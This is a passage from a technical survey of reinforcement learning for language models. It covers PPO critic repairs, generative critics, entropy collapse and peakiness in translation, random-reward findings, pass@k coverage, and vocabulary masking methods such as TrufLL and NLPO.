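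The other was λ = 0.95, a value that had worked for simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and not just at the end. *VAPO* (2025) points out that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, so a token 100 places before the end gets almost no direct signal from the score. Critics trained with the same λ learn their early estimates almost entirely from their own later ones.

### Repairing the critic for long answers

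*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* pretrained the critic to give it a better starting point. The policy stayed frozen and wrote answers while the critic learned to predict their actual final scores. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its outputs settled into the right range, and then slowly, as it learned which partial answers were promising. Training into the slow phase improved later results. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150, by which point the critic may have begun to overfit.

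The other fix was to use different values of λ for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. The critic trained with λ = 1, so every position received the full score. Keeping the policy's λ below 1 reduced the noise in its updates. Accuracy was 41.9% with λ = 0.99 and 41.3% with 0.95, but 29.4% with 1. The paper argues that combining different values adds no bias, but its proof covers only the estimate subtracted as a baseline. Below λ = 1, the advantage also contains estimates for later positions, and errors in those estimates bias the gradient.

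*VAPO*, from the same company, ByteDance, kept both fixes and made the policy's λ depend on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1 / (α l)

With α at 0.05, the length rule sets λ to 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The full system scored 60 on AIME 2024, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. It scored 45 without the length rule, 33 without the separate λ values, and 11 without value pretraining. Standard PPO scored 5. DAPO had the best earlier result without a critic, at 50, so using a badly initialized critic was much worse than using none.

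It is less clear how much the repaired critic contributed. *VAPO* took the DAPO score from the earlier report instead of running the two methods side by side. It also added an imitation loss on the model's own correct answers, which is unrelated to the critic. Without that loss, VAPO scored 54, which cuts its lead over DAPO from ten points to four.

The length rule also leaves the policy heavily dependent on the critic, because the final score's weight in the first token's advantage is roughly e^(−1/α) at any length, or about two billionths when α is 0.05. Venkatraman and colleagues later gave the final score much more weight. They tried λ = 0.999888, which leaves 40% of the signal after 8,192 tokens, and it worked better than λ = 1 on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. Coarse searches that compare only 0.95 with 1 miss the useful values between them.

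### The return of critics in 2026

Even a carefully pretrained critic may be unable to predict well. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy, using ten random seeds for each setup. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the error varied sharply between seeds at every size.

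They suggest that the problem is the form of the prediction. An ordinary critic must produce its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, but judging a half-finished proof may take many steps of reasoning. Complexity theory gives examples of decision problems whose values a network of fixed depth almost certainly can't compute, however wide it is. These examples don't show that school mathematics is such a problem, so the scaling experiment is the better evidence.

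Their alternative is a generative critic, a language model that reasons in writing about a partial answer and then rates its chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial answer correctly. Without training for this task, even GPT-5 made poor estimates, with a mean squared error of 0.129, while the trained 8-billion-parameter critic got 0.051. The trained critic identified the most promising of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing. Each training iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as one with standard PPO.

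Venkatraman and colleagues instead gave the critic more information, reviving the idea that Bahdanau and colleagues had used for translation. The critic may receive anything that doesn't depend on the token under evaluation, given the text so far. A reference solution qualifies, and so do other answers to the same prompt with their scores, but the rest of the current answer does not. They tested this on 4-billion-parameter models with λ = 1, so the critic served purely as a baseline:

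- On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, an ordinary critic beat the group average, and one with the correct answer did better still.
- On predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. A critic that received three other answers and their scores beat both.
- On Sudoku, filled in one cell at a time, the ordinary critic did much worse than the group average. To value a half-filled grid it more or less has to solve the puzzle. A critic with the solved grid beat the group average.

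A poorly trained critic can be a worse baseline than the group average, especially early in training, so they also tried mixing the two:

b = (1 − ρ) × group average + ρ × V(sₜ)

Here the group average leaves out the current answer. The weight ρ starts at 0, and after each batch the program updates it toward the mixture that would have best predicted the scores. The mixture beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks Venkatraman and colleagues tried, including formal proofs. On Sudoku it still trailed the group average, even though ρ ended higher there than on any other task. The critic had evidently become useful by the end of training. They suspect that in the runs with an ordinary critic, which they had pretrained for only 20 steps, the critic's poor early estimates had done lasting damage.

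Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, studied what the critic learns during pretraining. When their 35-billion-parameter model began reinforcement learning, only 5% of its answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, but by step 1,600, 62% were. A critic trained only on the early answers is likely to treat length as a sign of failure, and it will then undervalue the long answers the policy is learning to write. They therefore pretrained the critic on answers from policies of different strengths, taken from earlier experiments. The final average on seven tests was 80.8, against 79.9 with answers from the starting policy alone, though the mixed set also had five times as many answers.

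They also found that the value head, with just 2,048 parameters, accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten critic updates. For a value head with weights w, internal state h and error e, the gradient with respect to w is e h, while the gradient passed back to the rest of the network is e w. The states are large and the initial weights tiny, so the first gradient is much larger than the second. Training programs usually cap the total norm, often at 1, and scale the whole gradient down when it exceeds the cap. The head's large gradient therefore also shrank the gradient for the rest of the network. With a cap of 1, the program scaled down 99.7% of updates.

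Fixing this had modest effects. Raising the cap to 10 reduced the share of scaled updates to 12.5%, but the critic's final loss was 0.20 with the original cap, the higher cap, and no cap. Smaller initial weights for the head helped more, cutting the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45, though the final loss only fell from 0.24 to 0.21.

### Critics against group baselines

These comparisons use the same starting model and training data for both methods. Scores are average accuracies in percent.

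| Comparison | Policy size | Tests | Group baseline | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* | 32B | AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 48.8 |
| Shan and colleagues, ordinary critic | 8B | Six mathematics tests | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Shan and colleagues, generative critic | 8B | Six mathematics tests | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1.5B (Qwen2.5-Math) | Five mathematics tests | 42.7 | 43.3 |
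| Shen and colleagues | 1.5B (R1-Distill) | AIME 2024–2026 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | 35B | Seven reasoning tests | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | 397B | Five reasoning tests | 85.1 | 87.3 |

The ten-point gain in the top row probably reflects the group baseline as much as the critic. DAPO scored 50 with the same family of models and no critic, though its training data differed. When Shan and colleagues ran the repaired PPO on a smaller model, it led GRPO by only 0.2 points, and repeated runs confirmed that the two were about equal. People who dropped critics in 2024 and 2025 therefore seem to have lost little on tasks like these, even if the poor results that discouraged them came partly from bad settings.

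The newer critics have a more consistent lead, but it is small and they require extra computation. Most of the generative critic's gain came from two of the six tests, and on AIME 2025 it scored slightly below GRPO. Shen and colleagues' method took 27% to 40% more time per update than the group baseline, and they didn't repeat their runs with different seeds. Part of their 4.1-point lead with the 35-billion-parameter model came from using the critic to pick prompts of medium difficulty. With random prompts, the critic's score was 79.0 and its lead was 2.6 points. The largest model gained 2.2 points without this prompt selection.

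The case for a critic is stronger when each prompt gets only one answer. Training then doesn't have to wait for the slowest answer in each group, but there is no group to average. Shen and colleagues compared their critic with two methods that subtract an average over the whole batch, which ignores how hard each prompt is. At 35 billion parameters, the critic reached 80.9, about the same as with groups, while the other two methods peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then got worse. On one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, though, a batch-average method scored slightly higher than the critic, 30.4 to 29.8.

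## Large vocabularies and the limits of exploration

Baselines and critics help a model learn more from the texts it generates, but neither can score a text the model never generates. A policy that picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands will sample only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and researchers long suspected that this was why reinforcement learning helped so little with language. The effect of vocabulary size depends on how many of those tokens the model gives a meaningful probability.

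### Nominal and effective action space

GPT-2 chooses from a nominal action space of 50,257 tokens at each step, so it can write about 10¹¹³ different texts in 24 steps. Atari games, on which many reinforcement learning methods succeeded, have at most 18 actions per step.

The effective action space is far smaller, because a trained model gives most tokens almost no probability. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction* (2018) pointed out that a 100-word sentence uses at most 100 different words, and proposed picking a small vocabulary for each input in advance. The usual measure of how many choices a model really has is entropy:

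H = − Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. A distribution with entropy H is as unpredictable as a choice among e^H equally likely tokens if H is in nats, or 2^H if it is in bits. An entropy of 3 therefore corresponds to about 20 tokens in nats but 8 in bits, and many papers don't give the unit.

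*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) reported an average entropy of 3.45 for a German–English translator, without giving a unit. That is equivalent to choosing each token from 31 equally likely options if the unit is nats, or 11 if it is bits, out of a vocabulary of 30,715. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported about 0.47 for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, also without a unit. That is equivalent to 1.6 options per token in nats or 1.4 in bits. At that entropy, there are roughly 80,000 typical 24-token texts in nats, or 2,500 in bits, instead of 10¹¹³.

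Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature τ divides the model's raw token scores z before they become probabilities, so π(a) is proportional to exp(z_a / τ). Values below 1 shift probability toward tokens that are already likely, so the sampling distribution had lower entropy than the model's own.

These averages also hide a lot of variation between positions. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that high-entropy tokens tend to come at logically important places, such as the start of a new line of reasoning.

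### Shrinking the vocabulary

Take a single context in which every token a has its own adjustable score. The expected REINFORCE update to that score is proportional to

π(a) ( r(a) − r̄ )

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. If 50,000 useless tokens share a probability of 0.001, they have almost no effect on training. The probability of the good token matters much more. At 1 in 10,000, the model has to visit the same context about 10,000 times to try that token once, however long the rest of the list is.

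In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary size on models translating four languages into English. Reinforcement learning improved an imitation-trained model by an average of 0.3 BLEU points with the usual 17,000 to 31,000 output tokens, and by 1.2 points with 1,000. However, the small-vocabulary models started one to three points lower and still finished behind in every language, so part of their larger gain may have come from weaker models being easier to improve. Cutting the vocabulary also splits words into more pieces, so the length of each text in tokens and the probability of each choice changed along with vocabulary size.

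The other experiment didn't change the vocabulary. The last layer of a language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well its vector matches the model's internal state. If two tokens have similar vectors, an update that changes the internal state in favor of one also favors the second, even if the model never sampled the second. In a toy problem with 10 actions, each copied 400 times, learning was faster when all copies of an action started with the same vector. The shared vectors made the 4,000 actions behave more like 10, without giving the model any information about which actions earned a reward.

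For translation, Yehudai and colleagues took the token vectors from BERT, a language model trained on far more text, and kept them fixed. The resulting model scored 1.5 BLEU points higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. About 1.1 of those points were already there after imitation training with the BERT vectors, but the gain from reinforcement learning itself also rose, from 0.2 to 0.6 points. So the nominal size of the vocabulary seems to matter somewhat, mainly when the model can't apply what it learns about one token to similar ones.

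### The softmax simulation

Choshen and colleagues had been much more pessimistic three years earlier. They argued that reinforcement learning could do little more than reorder the few tokens a translation model already ranked highest.

To test this, they simulated the last step of a translator in isolation, with one context and a separate adjustable score for each of 30,715 tokens. The starting scores came from a real translation model. They chose one token as the right answer and gave it a reward of 2. The ten tokens the model initially favored earned 1, and all others earned 0.

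REINFORCE made the right token the most likely one within 100,000 steps when it started in second place, but not when it started third or fourth. From lower ranks, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, about as many as Choshen and colleagues estimate for an entire translation run. Meanwhile, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the policy became nearly deterministic.

The real translation model already ranked the right token first in about two thirds of contexts. In roughly half of the remaining contexts, it ranked the right token fourth or lower. If the simulation's results hold for the real model, reinforcement learning has almost no chance of correcting those errors.

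The simulation makes learning easier in some ways, because the reward is free of noise and arrives for every token, and the step size is large. But it uses a table of separate scores, so it can't apply what it learns in one context to another, which is what neural networks are best at. A translation model that finds a good word in one sentence may start to prefer it in a thousand similar ones.

### Why a constant reward makes a distribution peakier

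The collapse in entropy was only partly due to the reward favoring some tokens. Choshen and colleagues also tested a reward of 1 for every token, which makes the expected update exactly zero. A single step still lowered entropy from 2.9 to 2.85 on average over 10,000 trials. They call this growing concentration of probability on the most likely tokens the peakiness effect.

As a simple example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The only parameter is the log-odds of A, and the step size is 1.

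- If the model samples A, the log-odds rise by 0.3 and A's probability goes to 0.76.
- If it samples B, the log-odds fall by 0.7 and A's probability goes to 0.54.

The log-odds don't change on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. But the distribution becomes more peaked seven times out of ten, and the average entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.594 nats.

Peaked distributions are also hard to leave. Once A has a probability of 0.99, sampling it changes the log-odds by only 0.01, and B comes up once in 100 samples. Over many steps, chance alone therefore tends to concentrate the probability on one token. A baseline of 1 would prevent this, because the reward minus the baseline would always be zero.

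### The constant-reward translation test

Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German–English translator with REINFORCE. The reward for each word was the average BLEU score of 20 rollouts. Training raised test BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1, BLEU reached 30.72.

They suspected that both gains came from the model's output distribution becoming more peaked. In the run with the real reward, average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Subtracting a constant so that rewards averaged zero stopped the model from learning, although centering the reward sped up learning in their simulations.

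So the model could get almost the entire gain without any information about quality. That is damning for this setup, but the BLEU reward had little information to add here. The model had already learned by imitation from the same dataset, with the correct translations as targets, and the BLEU score was computed from those same translations.

### Minimum risk training

Many translation researchers used a different method, minimum risk training. The model writes a set S of translations, and training maximizes the average reward within that set:

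Σ_{y ∈ S} Q(y) R(y),  where Q(y) = π(y | x)^α / Σ_{y′ ∈ S} π(y′ | x)^α

Small values of α make the weights Q more equal, so an unlikely translation counts nearly as much as a likely one. The gradient works out to

α Σ_{y ∈ S} Q(y) ( R(y) − R̄ ) ∇ log π(y | x)

where R̄ is the Q-weighted average reward of the set. The method therefore has a baseline built in. At α = 0.005, a common setting, Q is almost uniform, and minimum risk training closely resembles subtracting the group average, as GRPO does. A constant reward produces no update at all.

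Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training doesn't generally maximize the expected reward. In their example with three possible outputs, it settles on a parameter value of 0.295, while the best value is 0.25. This lowers the expected reward by only about 0.002, so the flaw may not matter much in practice. In their softmax simulation, minimum risk training caused less peakiness than REINFORCE but had the same trouble promoting tokens that started third or lower in probability.

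### The reply: changing the domain

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested a setting where the model had more to learn from the reward. They trained one German–English model on the IWSLT14 dataset and another on WMT15, then applied reinforcement learning to both on IWSLT14 sentences. The first model had seen this data before, but for the second it was a new domain. During reinforcement learning, the models received only BLEU scores, not the reference translations. The table shows test BLEU with a beam of five candidates, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

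| Method | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward with average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| The same at temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the new domain, informative rewards raised scores by as much as 4.5 points with policy gradients and 6.7 with minimum risk training. The constant reward made scores fall during training, and with a tenth of the learning rate it raised them by only 0.09. Training the model to imitate its own translations of the new sentences didn't help either, so the gains weren't just due to seeing new inputs.

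The new-domain runs are also strong evidence against peakiness as a general explanation. Under the constant reward, the model became more confident but less accurate. The average probability of the top token rose by 0.52, more than with any informative reward, but the probability of the reference tokens fell by 0.12. With the BLEU reward, the probability of the reference tokens rose by 0.10.

Negative feedback, which raw BLEU scores can't provide without rescaling or a baseline, seems to have mattered a lot. More surprisingly, without a baseline, lowering the sampling temperature to 0.8 raised the new-domain score from 22.62 to 23.82, while increasing it to 1.2 reduced the score to 21.58. In the same-domain runs, a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks but didn't improve BLEU. More exploration doesn't necessarily help when most unlikely tokens are wrong.

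Kiegeland and Kreutzer didn't reproduce the original gain from a constant reward, and it isn't clear why. Their models and learning rates differed from the original ones, and in the same-domain run the constant reward raised the top token's probability by only 0.017, so that run was a weak test of whether peakiness can help there. They showed that low-ranked tokens can move up, but supervised fine-tuning on the reference translations scored 29.38 in the new domain, well above any of their reinforcement learning runs. Both papers found little to gain on data the model had already been trained on, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that all these methods would fail if training started from a randomly initialized model.

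### Random rewards in reasoning models

The argument returned in 2025, with much larger gains. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and decided each reward by a coin flip. A constant reward would have had no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group average. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

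The result didn't carry over to most other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model often wrote Python code in its reasoning, without running it. Its answers were right 61% of the time when they included code and 28% when they didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness.

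Shao and colleagues attribute this to PPO's clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops getting upward pushes at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Random upward and downward pushes therefore don't quite cancel, and tokens that were already likely become more likely.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, which they calculate is far too few to explain the gains. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Entropy fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones, so the model could improve even as its probabilities became more spread out. They also got gains from random rewards with a stronger distilled Llama model, and suggest that random rewards do less damage when most of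 a model's answers are already right.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Either way, a gain on an old benchmark with a single model family is weak evidence that a reward taught the model anything.

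### Entropy collapse

Entropy usually falls during reasoning training, even when the rewards are correct. Researchers call a drop to a very low level entropy collapse. The model then writes nearly the same answer every time, so there is little to compare within a group of samples.

A formula that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work gives the approximate change in entropy for a small step of size η:

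ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(y | x), A(x, y) )

When the answers that score above average are also the more likely ones, as is normal once a model is fairly good, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises when unlikely answers score best. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested a version of this approximation on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints from 11 runs. The approximation correctly predicted the direction of the change in entropy in 42 of them, and its median error was 12.7%.

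The formula fails for random rewards because it keeps only the first-order effect of an update. Random rewards have zero covariance with log π on average, so the formula predicts no change in entropy. But entropy can change even when the average update is zero, as in the two-token example. Chen and colleagues derived the next term. With two possible actions and no clipping, random rewards lower entropy on average if the more likely action has a probability below 0.824. Above that, updates that make the two probabilities more equal are rare but large enough to raise entropy on average.

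The covariance also suggests which tokens contribute most to entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identified tokens with positive advantages as the main cause. It also found that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. *UloRL* (2025) narrowed the cause to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. Reinforcing these tokens teaches the model almost nothing and takes probability away from the alternatives. When training skipped them, entropy rose instead of falling on all three models tested.

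Sampling at a higher temperature is a simpler remedy, but according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) it only delays entropy collapse. Pushing entropy up can also make a model's output meaningless, as happened in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* after training runs in which entropy exploded. The nominal action space is the whole vocabulary, and most tokens make no sense at any given point in a text, so a model that spreads its probability over all of them mostly produces nonsense.

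### New solutions or likelier old ones

Yue and colleagues studied whole solutions, where a claim similar to Choshen and colleagues' claim about single tokens can be made. They asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it sometimes got right.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 80% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, because the model used to solve the second problem in most sets of 256 attempts and now rarely does.

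They observed a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the results, in percent, of GRPO training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition mathematics dataset.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
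| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Trained models for code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. Lucky guesses were not the main reason the base models solved more problems. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, and for 24 of 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning.

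Entropy collapse explains part of the drop in pass@k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the score stayed below the base model's. One suggested explanation for the rest is the vast action space. Pretraining makes exploration possible by steering the model toward sensible text, but it also means the model rarely samples text unlike what it already tends to produce, and when it does, the result is usually wrong.

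The loss of coverage isn't inevitable. In their comparison of six algorithms, three finished with a slightly higher pass@256 on new problems than the base model, though by at most 0.6 points. Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability, but a solution it writes once in a million attempts is very unlikely to appear in 256 samples. If training raises that rate to one in ten, the model has in practice gained a new ability.

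In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the limit. Problems the model never solves give GRPO no signal, so in each of three rounds they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the edge of the model's ability, then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge. They then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

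The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so this result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found that imitating a stronger model expands what a model can solve. It shows that a few well-placed examples can give reinforcement learning something to build on. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled runs expanded the range of solvable problems without a teacher's help. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their own runs lasted a few hundred steps, so their results don't establish a limit for longer training.

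## Masking unlikely tokens during training

Masking sets the probability of some unlikely tokens to zero while the policy generates its training texts. If most unlikely tokens are wrong, this avoids wasting samples on them.

### How a mask works

At each position, the program chooses a set of allowed tokens and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and samples a token from them. A common way to choose the set is top-p, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p.

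Suppose a captioning model with a vocabulary of five tokens has written "a man riding a", and p is 0.9.

| Token | Probability | Running total | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.55 | 0.55 | yes | 0.598 |
| bike | 0.25 | 0.80 | yes | 0.272 |
| wave | 0.12 | 0.92 | yes | 0.130 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.97 | no | 0 |
| of | 0.03 | 1.00 | no | 0 |

Programs usually replace the raw scores of forbidden tokens with a large negative number before converting scores to probabilities. This also affects training, because the gradient for the masked tokens' scores is zero. For example, if the model samples "horse" and the advantage is 1, the gradient with respect to the five scores is 0.402, −0.272, −0.130, 0 and 0.

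*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proved that the gradient computed with masking is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Masking either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The proof covers games, where the rules determine the mask. A top-p mask also depends on the policy's own parameters, and the gradient ignores the jump in probability when a token enters or leaves the set of allowed tokens.

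### From text games to free text

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a simple strategy game where the agent first picks a unit to command. On the largest map, only 2 of the 576 choices were valid. With a mask, PPO learned to gather all the nearby resources and scored 40 on all four map sizes. Penalizing invalid choices instead of masking them worked only on the smallest map, and the average score on the other three never exceeded 1.

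Text adventures are harder because the player types commands freely and the game doesn't list the valid ones. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) used the game Zork, which responds to a senseless command with a message such as "There are no trees to climb". A second network learned to predict these rejections, and the agent considered only the commands that this network didn't rule out. Rejections are easier to learn from than points because they arrive immediately. To avoid discarding good commands on little evidence, the program subtracted a margin for uncertainty from each prediction before comparing it with a threshold.

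When choosing from 215 commands in one part of the game, this agent did about as well as one given a hand-picked list of 35, and much better than one without elimination. Even with elimination, a larger action space lowered its score in the full game, from 39 of 350 points with 131 commands taken from a tutorial to 16 with 1,227.

*Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed list with commands proposed by a language model. The first Zork game recognizes 697 words, which gives more than 200 billion possible four-word commands. The model, CALM, was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on transcripts of people playing text games. It proposed 30 commands in each situation, and a separate network learned by reinforcement which one to choose. On 28 games that weren't in the transcripts, this agent earned 9.4% of the available points on average, compared with 5.6% for a program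 with handwritten rules. The best agent with access to the true list of valid commands earned 13.0%.

When CALM generated only 10 commands, the score fell to 5.6%. The top ten were mostly simple commands like "east", and more complex ones like "open case with key" tended to rank lower. With 20 or 40 commands, the score was about the same as with 30. The mask doesn't seem to have been the main limit, because an agent that reliably repeated its best training result in each game would have averaged 14.7%.

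### TrufLL: a mask from a general language model

*Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe et al., 2021) applied the idea to writing sentences word by word. In its method, TrufLL, the policy starts with random weights, and a separate pretrained language model supplies the mask for each word.

The policy receives an image and an answer, such as a photo of a black cat and the word "black", and must write a question that fits them. A trained question-answering model then answers the question, and the reward depends on how well its answer matches the original one. The language model used for masking doesn't receive the image. It can rule out ungrammatical words, but the policy has to learn whether the question should be about a cat or a car.

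The experiments used the CLEVR dataset, which has artificial images of simple shapes and a vocabulary of 86 words, and the VQAv2 dataset, which has ordinary photos and a vocabulary of 14,810 words. The mask allowed only words whose probability was above a fixed threshold. The task-specific masks came from language models trained on each dataset's own questions. The table shows the share of questions that led to the intended answer.

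| Method | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| PPO from random weights | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| The same with a KL penalty toward the general model | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| TrufLL, general mask | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| TrufLL, task-specific mask | 0.56 | 0.35 |

On VQAv2, training failed completely without the mask, but with it the result was close to that of imitation. A KL penalty toward the same general model didn't help.

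TrufLL avoids training the policy on example questions, but it still used some task data. For VQAv2, the general model was GPT-2 with a prompt containing 100 questions from the dataset. For CLEVR, it was a small model trained on two closely related datasets. The question-answering models that computed the rewards were also trained on the task datasets.

The questions on CLEVR lacked variety, and ten samples for the same image and answer were nearly identical. On VQAv2, the questions were about as varied as those from imitation-trained models, and human judges found the language about as good, but the questions fit the images less well.

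The rule for choosing the mask also mattered. On CLEVR, always allowing the ten most likely words gave the general-mask version its highest score, 0.52, but the text had a perplexity of 151 under the general model, compared with 3 when the mask used the probability threshold. If only two words make sense at some position, a fixed set of ten includes eight that don't.

### NLPO: a mask from the policy itself

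Because they suspected that the large action space was "a core cause of instability", Ramamurthy and colleagues added a top-p mask to PPO. In their method, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), the mask comes from a copy of the policy:

1. The copy determines the top-p set at each position, and the policy samples only from that set.
2. PPO updates the policy, while the copy stays the same.
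3. After a set number of updates, the program replaces the copy with the current policy.

The copy therefore gradually learns the vocabulary of the task, which a frozen reference model can't do.

On the task of continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, the average scores over five seeds were:

| Method | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.489 |
| NLPO, p = 0.1 | 0.579 |
| NLPO, p = 0.5 | 0.588 |
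| NLPO, p = 0.9 | 0.611 |
| PPO without a mask | 0.602 |

The best NLPO score is only 0.009 above PPO's. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.023 for NLPO and 0.012 for PPO, so the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 0.012. PPO alone improved on the starting model by 0.113, compared with 0.122 for the best NLPO run. The tighter masks did worse than no mask.

NLPO did better in another set of runs, scoring 0.637 with p = 0.9 and a new copy every 20 updates, compared with 0.605 for PPO. But its score fell to 0.594 with a new copy after every update and to 0.603 with one every 50, so the advantage depended on tuning a setting that PPO doesn't have. Human raters found no significant difference between the two methods in coherence or sentiment when training started from the plain pretrained model.

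These results are weak support for the claim that vocabulary size was a core cause of instability. If it were, masking should have made a clear difference and reduced the variation across seeds. But NLPO's spread across seeds was about twice PPO's in the first set of runs and about half PPO's in the second.

The experiment doesn't rule the claim out either. All methods sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens (top-k sampling with k = 50), so even the PPO runs "without a mask" were probably choosing among at most 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. GPT-2's effective action space was also already small because the model was pretrained, and a mask with p = 0.9 removes at most a tenth of the probability. Masking made an enormous difference in TrufLL, whose policy started with random weights. Together, the results suggest that a large vocabulary is a serious obstacle for an untrained policy but a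 minor one for a pretrained model.

### When the mask removes the right tokens

A mask's quality depends on the model that produces it. If the mask removes a token the task requires, the policy never samples that token and can't learn that it earns a reward. When Yao and colleagues tried GPT-2 without training it on game transcripts, it failed to produce commands that the games could parse.

NLPO is vulnerable to this problem because its first mask comes from the starting model. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that a mask with no prior information about the task will eliminate the wrong actions. Their results on CommonGen, where the model must write a sensible sentence using a given set of words, fit this warning. The starting model was poor at the task, and without prior supervised fine-tuning, NLPO got a lower CIDEr score than PPO with five of the six rewards tested. With a mixture of CIDEr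 and another captioning measure as the reward, NLPO scored 4.4 and PPO 9.2, while imitation alone scored 16.4.

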